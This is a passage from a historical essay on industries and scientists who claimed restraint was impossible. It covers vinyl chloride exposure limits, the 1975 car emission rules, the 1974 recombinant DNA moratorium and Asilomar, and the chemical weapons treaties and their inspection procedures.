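In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the cost of compliance at no more than $278 million. OSHA itself had forecast $1 billion, more than three times as much, partly because nobody had foreseen a process that also saved raw material. In 1997 the federal Centers for Disease Control reported that workplaces "readily achieved" 1 ppm and that new cases of the cancer among PVC workers had virtually disappeared.

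The claim that the limit would close the industry was wrong, though this is a case of compliance and not of reversal.

### The 1975 cars

Car exhaust contains unburned fuel (hydrocarbons), carbon monoxide and oxides of nitrogen. In December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that 1975 models emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides for 1976 models. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), supporters in Congress called this "drastic medicine" and intended it to "force the state of the art". They included what one senator called an escape hatch, which let the EPA delay the limits for one year if the companies had tried in good faith and the technology was not available.

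Most engineers expected to use a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe containing metals such as platinum, on which leftover fuel and carbon monoxide burn to water and carbon dioxide. The carmakers had known about converters since the 1950s. They had also reversed themselves before on how soon they could fit exhaust controls. According to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, they told California in March 1964 that they could not fit the controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them converters from independent suppliers, which allowed it to make controls compulsory. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own devices for the 1966 model year after all.

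General Motors vice president Ernest Starkman testified to senators against the 1975 limits in March 1972. He said the company had 3,600 people working on exhaust, some part-time, and had examined over 600 catalysts (testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, 1972). A few test cars had run the full 50,000 miles over which the law required cars to meet the limits, but none had met them throughout. Starkman asked for more time. He also argued that the last part of the cut would cost more than it was worth, which is different from claiming it was impossible.

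The best-known warning is also Starkman's. He said it was conceivable that "complete stoppage of the entire production" could occur if GM had to put converters on all its 1975 models. CBS News' *Crying Wolf* reports that the company estimated the damage at $17 billion in lost national output and 800,000 lost jobs. Both CBS News and the Cry Wolf Project place the remark in testimony to Congress in 1972. It is not in his opening statement of that March, and the Cry Wolf Project's entry also carries a date in March 1973, when GM was making the same argument to the EPA. Starkman was describing a possible result of requiring converters on every car in the first year, not predicting that production would stop.

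In May 1972 William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused to give the carmakers a delay. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, had found that the necessary technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger manufacturers might have it in time. Senator Thomas Eagleton complained that the Academy relied on data from the carmakers, who then used the Academy to support their arguments. In February 1973 the appeals court sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus, holding that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one.

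By then the cars were better. Of the six cars in GM's latest test fleet that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the limits at the end and two more came close. "We are on a very steep learning curve," Starkman told the agency. In its new decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), the EPA estimated that GM could meet the 1975 limits on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55%, American Motors on 26% and Chrysler on none.

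Ruckelshaus also took the danger to production seriously. Equipping every new car would take about ten million converters a year, nobody had mass-produced them, and the carmakers had skipped many of their usual trials to be ready in time. He wrote that he might have discounted such fears if the carmakers alone had voiced them, but a company that made converter parts, and stood to lose from a delay, was just as worried. In April 1973 he granted the extra year and set temporary limits. The limits for California were stricter and would require converters on all cars sold there, about a tenth of the national total.

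| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Limit for 1974 cars | 3.0 | 28 |
| Temporary 1975 limit | 1.5 | 15 |
| Temporary 1975 limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The temporary national limits required cutting both pollutants by 83% compared with a car without controls, and the original limits required a cut of about 95%. Carmakers considered even the temporary limits too strict. Time reported that GM's chairman was "dismayed" and that Henry Ford II promised to look for ways to soften both sets of limits.

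GM then did what Starkman had warned about. Dexter reports that the company put converters on all its 1975 cars, including small ones that could have passed without them. Chrysler fitted them to 75% of its cars, Ford to 70% and American Motors to a third. An article from the magazine *Science*, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), puts GM's figure at 85%, still far more than California's share. According to the same article, GM had said in 1973 that converters on its 1975 models were out of the question, but now "it loves them". Car sales slumped that winter amid a recession and soaring fuel prices, but the feared stoppage did not come. By July 1976 one GM division had built its ten millionth converter, according to a museum record, The Henry Ford's *10 Millionth Catalytic Converter Built by AC Spark Plug Division*.

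Fuel economy explains much of the change. GM's 1974 cars had the worst mileage of any American manufacturer's, partly because engineers had detuned the engines to reduce emissions. With a converter to clean the exhaust, they could tune the engines for efficiency again. GM had also invested about $215 million in converters, by one estimate. So when Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, GM officials testified that converters were ready.

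GM reversed its position on the converter in little more than a year, but not on the full limits. In early 1975 the carmakers asked for a five-year freeze at the temporary levels.

### What a converter cost

As an example of industry exaggeration, the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* compares an early industry estimate of $860 a car with a National Academy of Sciences figure of $288. But the Academy produced its figure in 1972, more than two years before the first converters went on sale, so the comparison shows only that two forecasts differed. Most of the other figures in circulation are also forecasts.

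| Extra cost per car | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early industry estimate | $860 | Forecast |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1972 | $288 | Forecast |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1973 | $160 | Forecast |
| General Motors, to Congress | $150 | Forecast |
| Rise in sticker price, 1975 models | $110 | Outcome |

The Academy's $160 was for the whole emission system of a 1975 car compared with that of a 1973 car, and the catalyst accounted for only $57 of it. The $110, which comes from Dexter, can't be set against the industry's $860 to show that the industry was wrong by a factor of eight. The 1975 cars only had to meet the temporary limits, and a sticker price is what the company chose to charge. When GM introduced a more advanced converter system on some 1978 cars in California, the system cost it $165 to $185 a car, but it raised the price by $100. Studies that compare forecast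 and actual costs across many rules depend on pairs of figures like these. Still, if the true cost in 1975 was double the price rise, it was about a quarter of the industry's first estimate, before counting the fuel that owners saved.

### Law and agreement

Both industries said the limits could not be met, and then met them. But the limits applied to every competitor, so these cases are weak evidence about whether rivals could have agreed on restraint among themselves. The years before the limits give little reason to think so. After Dow recommended 50 ppm, the vinyl chloride industry stayed at 500 ppm for thirteen years. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. If the charge was true, the carmakers were able to cooperate, but did so to avoid restraint. By 1973 they could not even agree about converters, as a senator remarked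 in a debate printed in the Congressional Record.

The converter also required a change in fuel that no carmaker could make, because lead in gasoline ruins the catalyst. In 1957 the carmakers' researchers had judged converters the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, but thought it more practical to look for a catalyst that could survive lead than to take the lead out of the fuel. They never had to find one, because federal rules made low-lead gasoline available in time for the 1975 models. A carmaker in the 1960s could reasonably have said that it could not make converters work on its own.

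A common rule also works only if companies believe the government will enforce it. The D.C. Circuit thought in early 1973 that Ford was ahead of GM on the technology, and that this might hurt Ford. If the government insisted on the limits and then relaxed them because a competitor could not comply, Ford would have paid to equip its factories for cleaner cars that drove worse than its rivals'. A company that expects the government to relax a rule does better to lag behind. The judges also doubted that the EPA would use its power to stop the sale of cars that failed, because about one American job in seven depended on making cars. The penalty in the two-firm example would also have failed if both firms had expected the government to waive it.

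The restraint here was also milder than a phase-out, which ends sales of a product. PVC makers had to keep vinyl chloride gas away from their workers and carmakers had to clean up their cars' exhaust, but both could then sell as much as before.

### Did the delays make it possible?

The industry's best reply is that it never had to do what it had called impossible. The government gave companies more time and relaxed the rules, and the companies met the easier requirements.

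For vinyl chloride, the dates give this reply little support. The lawsuit delayed the start of the rule by about three months, from 1 January 1975 to 60 days after the ruling. The final limit of 1 ppm was hardly softer than the May proposal, because OSHA had defined "no detectable level" by instruments sensitive to about 1 ppm. The proposal had also allowed respirators where engineering controls fell short. The final rule did make one real concession. For roughly the first year, workers exposed to less than 25 ppm could choose not to wear a respirator, which spared the companies much of the expense and disruption they had predicted. But Goodrich announced its process before that year ended.

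The extra year cannot explain why GM's car production kept going when it fitted converters across its whole range, because GM did so in the 1975 model year, the year it had warned about. The delay was meant to let companies try converters in California first, but GM did not wait for the result. The softer limits may have helped, since a batch of mediocre converters would no longer have made GM's cars illegal to sell.

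The EPA's delay moved the full limits to 1976, Congress moved them to 1977, and in 1975 the EPA moved them to 1978. In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to the early 1980s, and loosened the planned nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. So nobody tested the claim that American carmakers could not meet the full limits in 1975, and Ruckelshaus, who had every reason to want it to be false, came to partly agree with it.

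Some foreign companies were quicker. In December 1972 the EPA certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a converter, although engineers generally thought the design suitable only for small cars. In June 1976 California announced that a Volvo with a new kind of converter that also controlled nitrogen oxides had met every limit Congress set in 1970 and used less fuel than the ordinary model. The American companies had assumed they would keep selling the same large cars, and critics in Detroit objected that the Volvo had only four cylinders and that its system would not suit bigger engines. By late 1979, about five years after the first 1975 models went on sale, manufacturers were selling six- and eight-cylinder cars with such systems in the United States.

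## Scientists will not hold back: the recombinant DNA moratorium

The law forced PVC makers and carmakers to hold back. In July 1974, eleven American biologists pledged to put off some of the most promising experiments in their field, though no law required it, and asked colleagues around the world to do the same.

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts up DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joins the pieces. Bacteria that take up the new molecule copy it every time they divide, so the researcher can make many copies of a gene from a frog or a virus, and may get the bacteria to make whatever the gene codes for.

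### From a telephone call to a moratorium

The worry began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he dropped the experiment after asking other scientists what they thought (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Pollack and a colleague also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* proposing that scientists give up part of their right to follow their curiosity. They never sent it because they feared that their director, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, would retaliate (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments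 that should not be done?*).

Such experiments soon became much easier. In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so fragments from any two organisms will join. Those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Their letter, quoted in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), warned of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked the Academy to set up a study group. The letter did not ask anyone to stop, although some later histories, including the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, date the call for a halt to this meeting.

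The Academy passed the problem to Berg. By then, other laboratories were requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled. In April 1974 his committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and agreed to ask for a temporary ban.

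*Science* printed the request on 26 July. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- building plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature;
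- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to any other DNA that copies itself independently.

The committee asked colleagues to weigh plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria carefully, but not to stop such work, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. The halt it requested on certain other experiments was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory body, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Its members conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

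### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the halt. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Most of the scientists wanted to resume work behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

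| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that should be no more harmful than the old ones | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Experiments that could well produce a dangerous agent | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria and plasmids that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
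| High | Possibly severe harm to people or the environment | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, bacteria and plasmids that have passed rigorous tests of confinement |

DNA from cold-blooded animals could be put into bacteria at the low level of containment. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, required the moderate level and a weakened host because it was more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. The tumour-virus experiments that Berg's committee had asked everyone to defer could now proceed under similar conditions. Three kinds of work remained off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture able to make a harmful product.

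The organisers had expected to lose a vote on the statement and planned not to hold one. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist on the organising committee, asked for one anyway. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of the meeting as a precedent for work on AI safety, reports that one observer counted no more than five or six hands against any part of the statement.

The NIH turned the principles into detailed guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK2 required a strain of *E. coli* so disabled that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium had lasted seven months in name, but some biologists waited much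 longer. Watson remembered a delay of a couple of years.

The NIH eased the rules for *E. coli* from January 1979, since no experiment had caused harm, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA work was unregulated. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. He thought his committee had overestimated the risk but had been sensible to be cautious when nobody had data. The disabled bacteria were also tougher than people had believed. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that his group later broke open ordinary *E. coli* next to disabled strains, and the disabled strains lived on the contents. If the organisms had been dangerous, disabling them would have protected people less well than the NIH assumed in its guidelines.

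### Who said it could not work?

It is hard to find a public claim of impossibility among the biologists of 1974 and 1975.

The nearest thing to a claim that scientists would not hold back is a worry of David Baltimore's, an MIT virologist who signed the letter of July 1974. According to the historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, Baltimore was concerned about whether so small a group could bring about a moratorium, and some people doubted that other scientists would go along because there was no precedent. Baltimore still joined in proposing the halt.

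Other scientists objected for different reasons. Niels Jerne, the Danish immunologist who chaired the council of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), told a magazine in August 1974 that simply calling a halt would not necessarily solve anything. He also called his own laboratory's plan to put human antibody genes into a bacterium "entirely harmless" (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). Some of those involved in drafting the 1974 letter opposed a moratorium because they thought scientific inquiry should be absolutely free.

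A complaint from Europe is closer to the claim that rivals would carry on. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, said in 1975 that someone had accused the Americans of running a "closed shop". According to the accusation, they had got the first interesting results and would probably keep exploring them while the moratorium kept everyone else out. Weissmann was repeating a rumour and did not say whether it was true. In 1974 he had helped write to EMBO, asking it to consider safety rules and to provide special laboratories for risky work.

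Watson and Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, were the best-known opponents at Asilomar, and both had Nobel prizes. Victor McElheny, who covered the meeting for *The New York Times*, recalled in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* that only these two warned about regulating risks that nobody could quantify. They said regulation might bring police into the laboratory. Cobb adds that they opposed both the pause and any declaration by the meeting. They were arguing that regulation was unwise, not impossible, and feared that it might work too well. Watson had asked for restraint when he signed the 1974 letter, but now opposed it. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator and another signer, also voted against the organisers at the end, objecting to letting them write up a "consensus" after everyone had gone home.

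The recombinant DNA moratorium fits the pattern of denial and reversal poorly, because the biologists proposed the restraint themselves and had not refused it earlier. The case is evidence that a profession can hold back, but it doesn't belong in a count of reversals.

### Why biologists kept to it

The National Library of Medicine states that the moratorium was "universally observed", and Berg used the same words. Nobody inspected laboratories, though, so the statement means that no breach came to light, and it comes largely from people who had asked for the halt. It is still plausible, because an academic gains little from an experiment he cannot publish, and publishing a forbidden one would have given him away.

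The field was also small. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, describes half a dozen productive British laboratories, a few French centres, mainly in Paris, and a larger American group spread between Boston and southern California (*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Its leaders met often, and members of Berg's committee had already explained the request at meetings in Belgium and New York before *Science* printed it. Berg thought that the technique was by then easy enough for a high school class, using reagents that anyone could buy. But newcomers often needed material from an established laboratory. According to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, began receiving requests in 1972 for a hybrid virus that he considered hazardous, and his superiors agreed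 that he should limit its distribution.

Most of these laboratories also depended on the same funders. The NIH paid for the great majority of American work on recombinant DNA and gave grants to some European laboratories. It could withdraw money from anyone who broke its guidelines. This dependence explains why researchers obeyed the guidelines, but it is a weaker explanation for the moratorium, which, as Grace points out, scientists kept to even though nobody enforced it.

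Fear of legislation probably also mattered more at Asilomar than it had in the summer of 1974. Brenner kept warning the meeting that the government would step in if it did nothing. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if an experiment hurt someone. Berg remembered that some of his colleagues "blanched", and the next morning they voted for rules. The threat of legislation grew after the meeting. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated banning all recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. The council later made the guidelines a city ordinance instead. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill that the governor vetoed, and members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which became law.

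The committee made a modest request in 1974. It kept the list of experiments short partly so that colleagues would accept it, and the promised meeting was only months away. Scientists who waited lost a little time, but so did their competitors, and they could do other recombinant experiments in the meantime. The list also partly suited the people who drew it up. Three of the signers had unpublished results from putting fruit-fly DNA into bacteria or their viruses, work they asked others only to weigh carefully. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser of Asilomar, later remarked that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. But Cohen and Boyer had pioneered the method with antibiotic-resistance plasmids, and the ban covered new work of that kind.

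Finally, there was not yet much money in recombinant DNA. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, but nobody had a product to sell. Genentech, which grew out of Boyer's efforts to commercialise the method, was founded in 1976. By then several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, and Yi notes that the team at Boyer's university broke the rules during that race. That one breach came when a great deal of money was at stake. Industry as a whole seems to have complied. Baltimore told Grace that all the companies obeyed every recommendation of the NIH's advisory committee, although the National Library of Medicine records that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their powers to make private laboratories comply.

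All these conditions held at once, so the case can't show which of them a moratorium could do without.

### What the meeting left out

Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by excluding two subjects, genetic engineering and weapons. He thought genetic engineering, including the alteration of human genes, would bring values and politics into a technical discussion. He said recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that. A working group had just drafted a statement asking for an international treaty against genetically altered microbes for any military purpose, but the organisers left it out. In the final session, some participants tried to add that certain experiments should never be done. Berg offered a sentence saying that a class of experiments should not be done with any containment "available today",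 which left open the possibility of doing them later, and the meeting adopted it.

Berg explained in his interview with Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. That sounds closer to calling restraint impossible than anything the biologists said about their own work, but it concerned what governments would do. It was also realistic, because the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme, FERMENT, to develop weapons with recombinant DNA, although it had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Scientists in a secret programme had no reason to observe a request in *Science*, so "universally observed" can apply only to those who worked in the open.

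The public was missing as well. No one from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, attended. The group sent a document that most participants "just read and threw away", according to Brenner. One member, Jonathan King, told an interviewer that going would have been "a set-up", with a single left-winger among 150 people. Critics have since argued that the participants treated the matter as a technical problem of laboratory safety and shut out people whom the technology might affect. Baltimore and Berg thought the meeting succeeded because of this narrow focus, since scientists could settle scientific questions in four days but not ethical ones.

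Both sides have a point, because limiting the discussion to laboratory safety made it easier for the scientists at Asilomar to agree but harder to win agreement outside the meeting. Fredrickson describes the following years as half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety". In *Taking responsibility* (*Science*, 2025), Hurlbut argued that Asilomar's real legacy was its approach to self-regulation, in which scientists keep the public's trust by governing themselves. That approach has since been tested several times.

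### Trying it again

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air. Forty virologists then agreed to pause such research for 60 days while they improved their safety procedures. Pollack and Cobb call this pause the only time since Asilomar that scientists had decided not to do potentially dangerous experiments. Like the first moratorium, it was short and narrow and involved few people. But in 2014 American and Japanese scientists built a virulent new flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and later that year the US government stopped funding such experiments. It lifted the ban in December 2017.

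Heritable genome editing was a harder test of scientists' restraint. CRISPR–Cas9, a tool that researchers developed from a bacterial immune system, made it cheap and easy to change DNA at a chosen place. A person who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In January 2015 eighteen people, mostly biologists, met in Napa, California, and that spring scientists once again proposed the restraint themselves. Two groups called in *Science* and *Nature* for colleagues to refrain from clinical uses. Baltimore was the first author of one appeal. He and his colleagues wanted to "strongly discourage" any attempt to make edited babies until scientists understood the safety problems, but they did not object to research on the method or to edits that patients could not pass on.

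Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argued that the plan copied Asilomar in a case where its method would not work. The biologists of 1975 could safely lift their moratorium because they could study the new organisms behind barriers before anyone else was exposed to them. An airline can likewise test on the ground, without passengers, whether telephones disturb a plane's instruments. With an edited embryo, research and use are much harder to separate. Scientists can check in the laboratory whether the editing tool cut in the right place, but not how the change will affect a person over a lifetime.

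In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child followed, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Hardly any of the conditions of 1974 applied to him. The editing tool was in laboratories all over the world, the appeal had no end date, and no common funder could punish everyone who ignored it. Other scientists with the same tool held back, and most of them condemned him, so his breach does not prove that restraint was impossible. But one person was enough to do what the appeal was meant to prevent. Pollack and Cobb wrote in 2022 that even after the outcry, scientists had not agreed on whether there should be a moratorium.

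The newest appeal concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and so might the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to pay for attempts.

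They had some of the advantages of the 1974 signers, since they asked for one narrow thing and included people who would have to give it up. Unlike Berg's committee, they set no date for a decision, so the restraint may have to last for decades. They also thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. If they were right, nobody can break the restraint yet, so the appeal remains untested in 2026. A biologist who supports it now gives up a distant project, whereas the signers of 1974 gave up experiments they could have done immediately.

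## Compliance cannot be checked: chemical and biological weapons

Unlike the biologists who proposed limits on their own work in 1974, American chemists at first fought a limit on theirs. In June 1925, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which outlawed the use of poison gas and germs in war. On 3 August the council of the American Chemical Society, the chemists' professional body, passed a resolution against it. The society reversed its position in 1970, and by 1973 it was asking the Senate to ratify the protocol without reservations.

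### The chemists change their minds

More than a thousand of the society's members were meeting in Los Angeles that week. According to the Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925), they called the ban a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States. They considered gas humane and said giving it up would mean going back to "the old butchery". They also thought ratification would hamper research for national defence, which they believed pacifists were trying to undermine.

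These were all claims that a ban would do harm. The claim that a ban could not work came from soldiers and diplomats. In 1920 a commission of military officers told the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, that limiting the production of gas in peacetime would not prevent its use in war, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, also quotes a French delegate, René Viviani, who said that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. Many of the chemicals had ordinary commercial uses, so governments could not simply close the plants that made them. In 1926 several prominent American army officers still believed that nobody could eliminate gas from warfare, according to *Poison Gas*, a newspaper report from San Francisco.

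The negotiators of 1925 avoided the difficulty by banning only the use of gas. Governments could still develop, make and store it, and Zanders notes that many reserved the right to stop following the Protocol if an enemy broke it first. A ban on use needs little inspection because a gas attack leaves victims, and the threat of retaliation serves as the penalty. The Protocol therefore left open whether anyone could control manufacture.

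The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it. The head of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the chemical industry, several veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society lobbied Congress against it, according to the online history *U.S. Ratification Failure*.

In August 1970 President Richard Nixon asked the Senate to ratify the Protocol after all, and a month later the society's board and council voted to support him. Alan Nixon (1973), a later president of the society, quoted their resolution in a letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The resolution contains almost no argument. The board and council said they had "thoroughly considered" the Protocol and the president's request, urged the Senate to ratify, and replaced their 1925 resolution with the new one. They did not say whether they still thought gas humane, or why a ban no longer endangered the country.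 In a 1974 letter to President Ford, which Price (1974) passed on to a senator, the society said it had changed its position after several years of serious study. That may be true, but the society announced the change only after President Nixon had asked the Senate to ratify.

In 1973 the society went further than the White House wanted. The administration said that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces had used in Vietnam. In June the society's board voted, with one dissent, to endorse a Senate resolution calling for ratification "without qualification", and the council agreed in August.

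Charles Price, a chemist at the University of Pennsylvania who had led the society in 1965, gave the reasons in an American Chemical Society (1974) letter to the Senate committee. By then the administration had promised to give up nearly every use it had made of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Price argued that the exemption therefore protected almost nothing of military value and might undermine the whole treaty. One suggested motive for keeping it was to spare the officers who had authorised those uses, but he thought that concern far too short-lived to justify permanently weakening the Protocol. He wrote that the Senate could ratify without the exemption, and the president could then announce separately which life-saving uses he considered outside the treaty.

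The Senate consented to the Protocol on 16 December 1974, after a compromise. The administration kept its interpretation of it but agreed to use tear gas only defensively, for instance to control rioting prisoners or to rescue downed aircrews, as the biologist Matthew Meselson recounted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992).

The society reversed its position completely and publicly, but this took 45 years, and most of the people who voted in 1970 cannot have voted in 1925. It is a weak example of a group abandoning a claim that restraint was impossible, because the chemists of 1925 had called the ban dangerous, and the society never claimed it was unenforceable.

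### Why manufacturers let inspectors in

No companies belonged to the society, although about 60% of its 109,000 individual members worked in industry in 1974. Companies had more at stake in the next treaty governments negotiated, which was to ban making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. Because the same chemicals and equipment often serve both weapons and ordinary products, checking compliance would require inspecting civilian plants.

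Manufacturers feared that an inspector from a rival country might learn their trade secrets, such as the temperature or catalyst that made a process profitable. They also expected declarations and visits to cost money and interrupt production.

In 1978 the American delegation to the talks invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's leading trade body, to advise it. Trade associations in Western Europe, Japan and Australia also advised their governments. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, credits this arrangement with building trust on both sides. Will Carpenter, a plant physiologist at Monsanto, represented the American manufacturers until 1994, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

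American companies also opened their plants for trial inspections while diplomats were still drafting the treaty. Managers could see how much an outsider would learn about their plants, and officials could see whether an inspection would reveal cheating. CSIS reports that the trials greatly helped both the industry and American officials decide that the proposed methods were effective and tolerable.

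The rule that mattered most to the companies was "managed access". Before inspectors enter a sensitive area, they negotiate with their hosts over what they may see. Managers can switch off computers, lock up papers, drape cloth over equipment and specify where the team may take samples. In return, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in some other way. If they won't show a reactor, for example, they might offer records of what went into it and what came out. The American chemical industry helped to write these rules, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000).

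The manufacturers' association eventually pledged its "unqualified support" for the treaty, and Tucker calls this endorsement crucial to the Senate's approval in 1997. He attributes the support to the association's long involvement in writing the rules on access and confidentiality.

The industry had other reasons to support a ban on chemical weapons. It had a poor reputation by the late 1980s, and supporting a ban was a way to repair some of the damage. Seven companies had settled a lawsuit over Agent Orange, a herbicide they supplied for the Vietnam War, and in 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people. A ban would also cost the industry little in sales, because weapons were a tiny part of its business and some firms no longer wanted any of it. In 1990 two American companies refused to sell the Army an ingredient it needed for new weapons.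 The finished treaty also restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that did not join, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs, so by 1997 American exporters would have lost business if the Senate had rejected it.

The industry lobbied against the mild treaty of 1925 but later helped to write a far stricter one, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was signed in Paris in January 1993. Manufacturers' only known objections to inspection were that it might be expensive and might expose their secrets. They negotiated over both points and got most of what they wanted. The claim that nobody could control the manufacture of gas came from the officers and diplomats of the 1920s.

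### How the chemical inspections work

The convention came into force in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs the inspectors.

Each member government first declares any chemical weapons it owns and the factories that made them, then destroys them while inspectors watch. It also reports every year on its civilian industry. The convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, based on how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A company that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical tells its government, which tells the OPCW.

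Routine inspections check whether the declarations are true, without implying any accusation. The OPCW chooses a declared plant and gives the government two days' notice if the plant is on the second list, or five days' notice if it is on the third. Inspectors can stay for up to four days at a plant on the second list and one day at a plant on the third. Managers brief the inspectors and show them around. The inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's equipment and records, and they may take samples. Much of the work is bookkeeping. For example, if a plant bought enough raw material to make 100 tonnes of a product and sold 80 tonnes, the inspectors want to know what happened to the rest.

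A government with a secret weapons factory will not declare it, however, so routine inspectors will never go there. The convention deals with this through challenge inspections, which work as follows:

1. A member government names a site in another member country, declared or not, and sets out the breach it suspects.
2. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous or abusive. That takes three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31 votes.
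3. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It has no right to refuse.
4. The inspectors go to the edge of the site and monitor what leaves it. Meanwhile the two sides negotiate over access, and the host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
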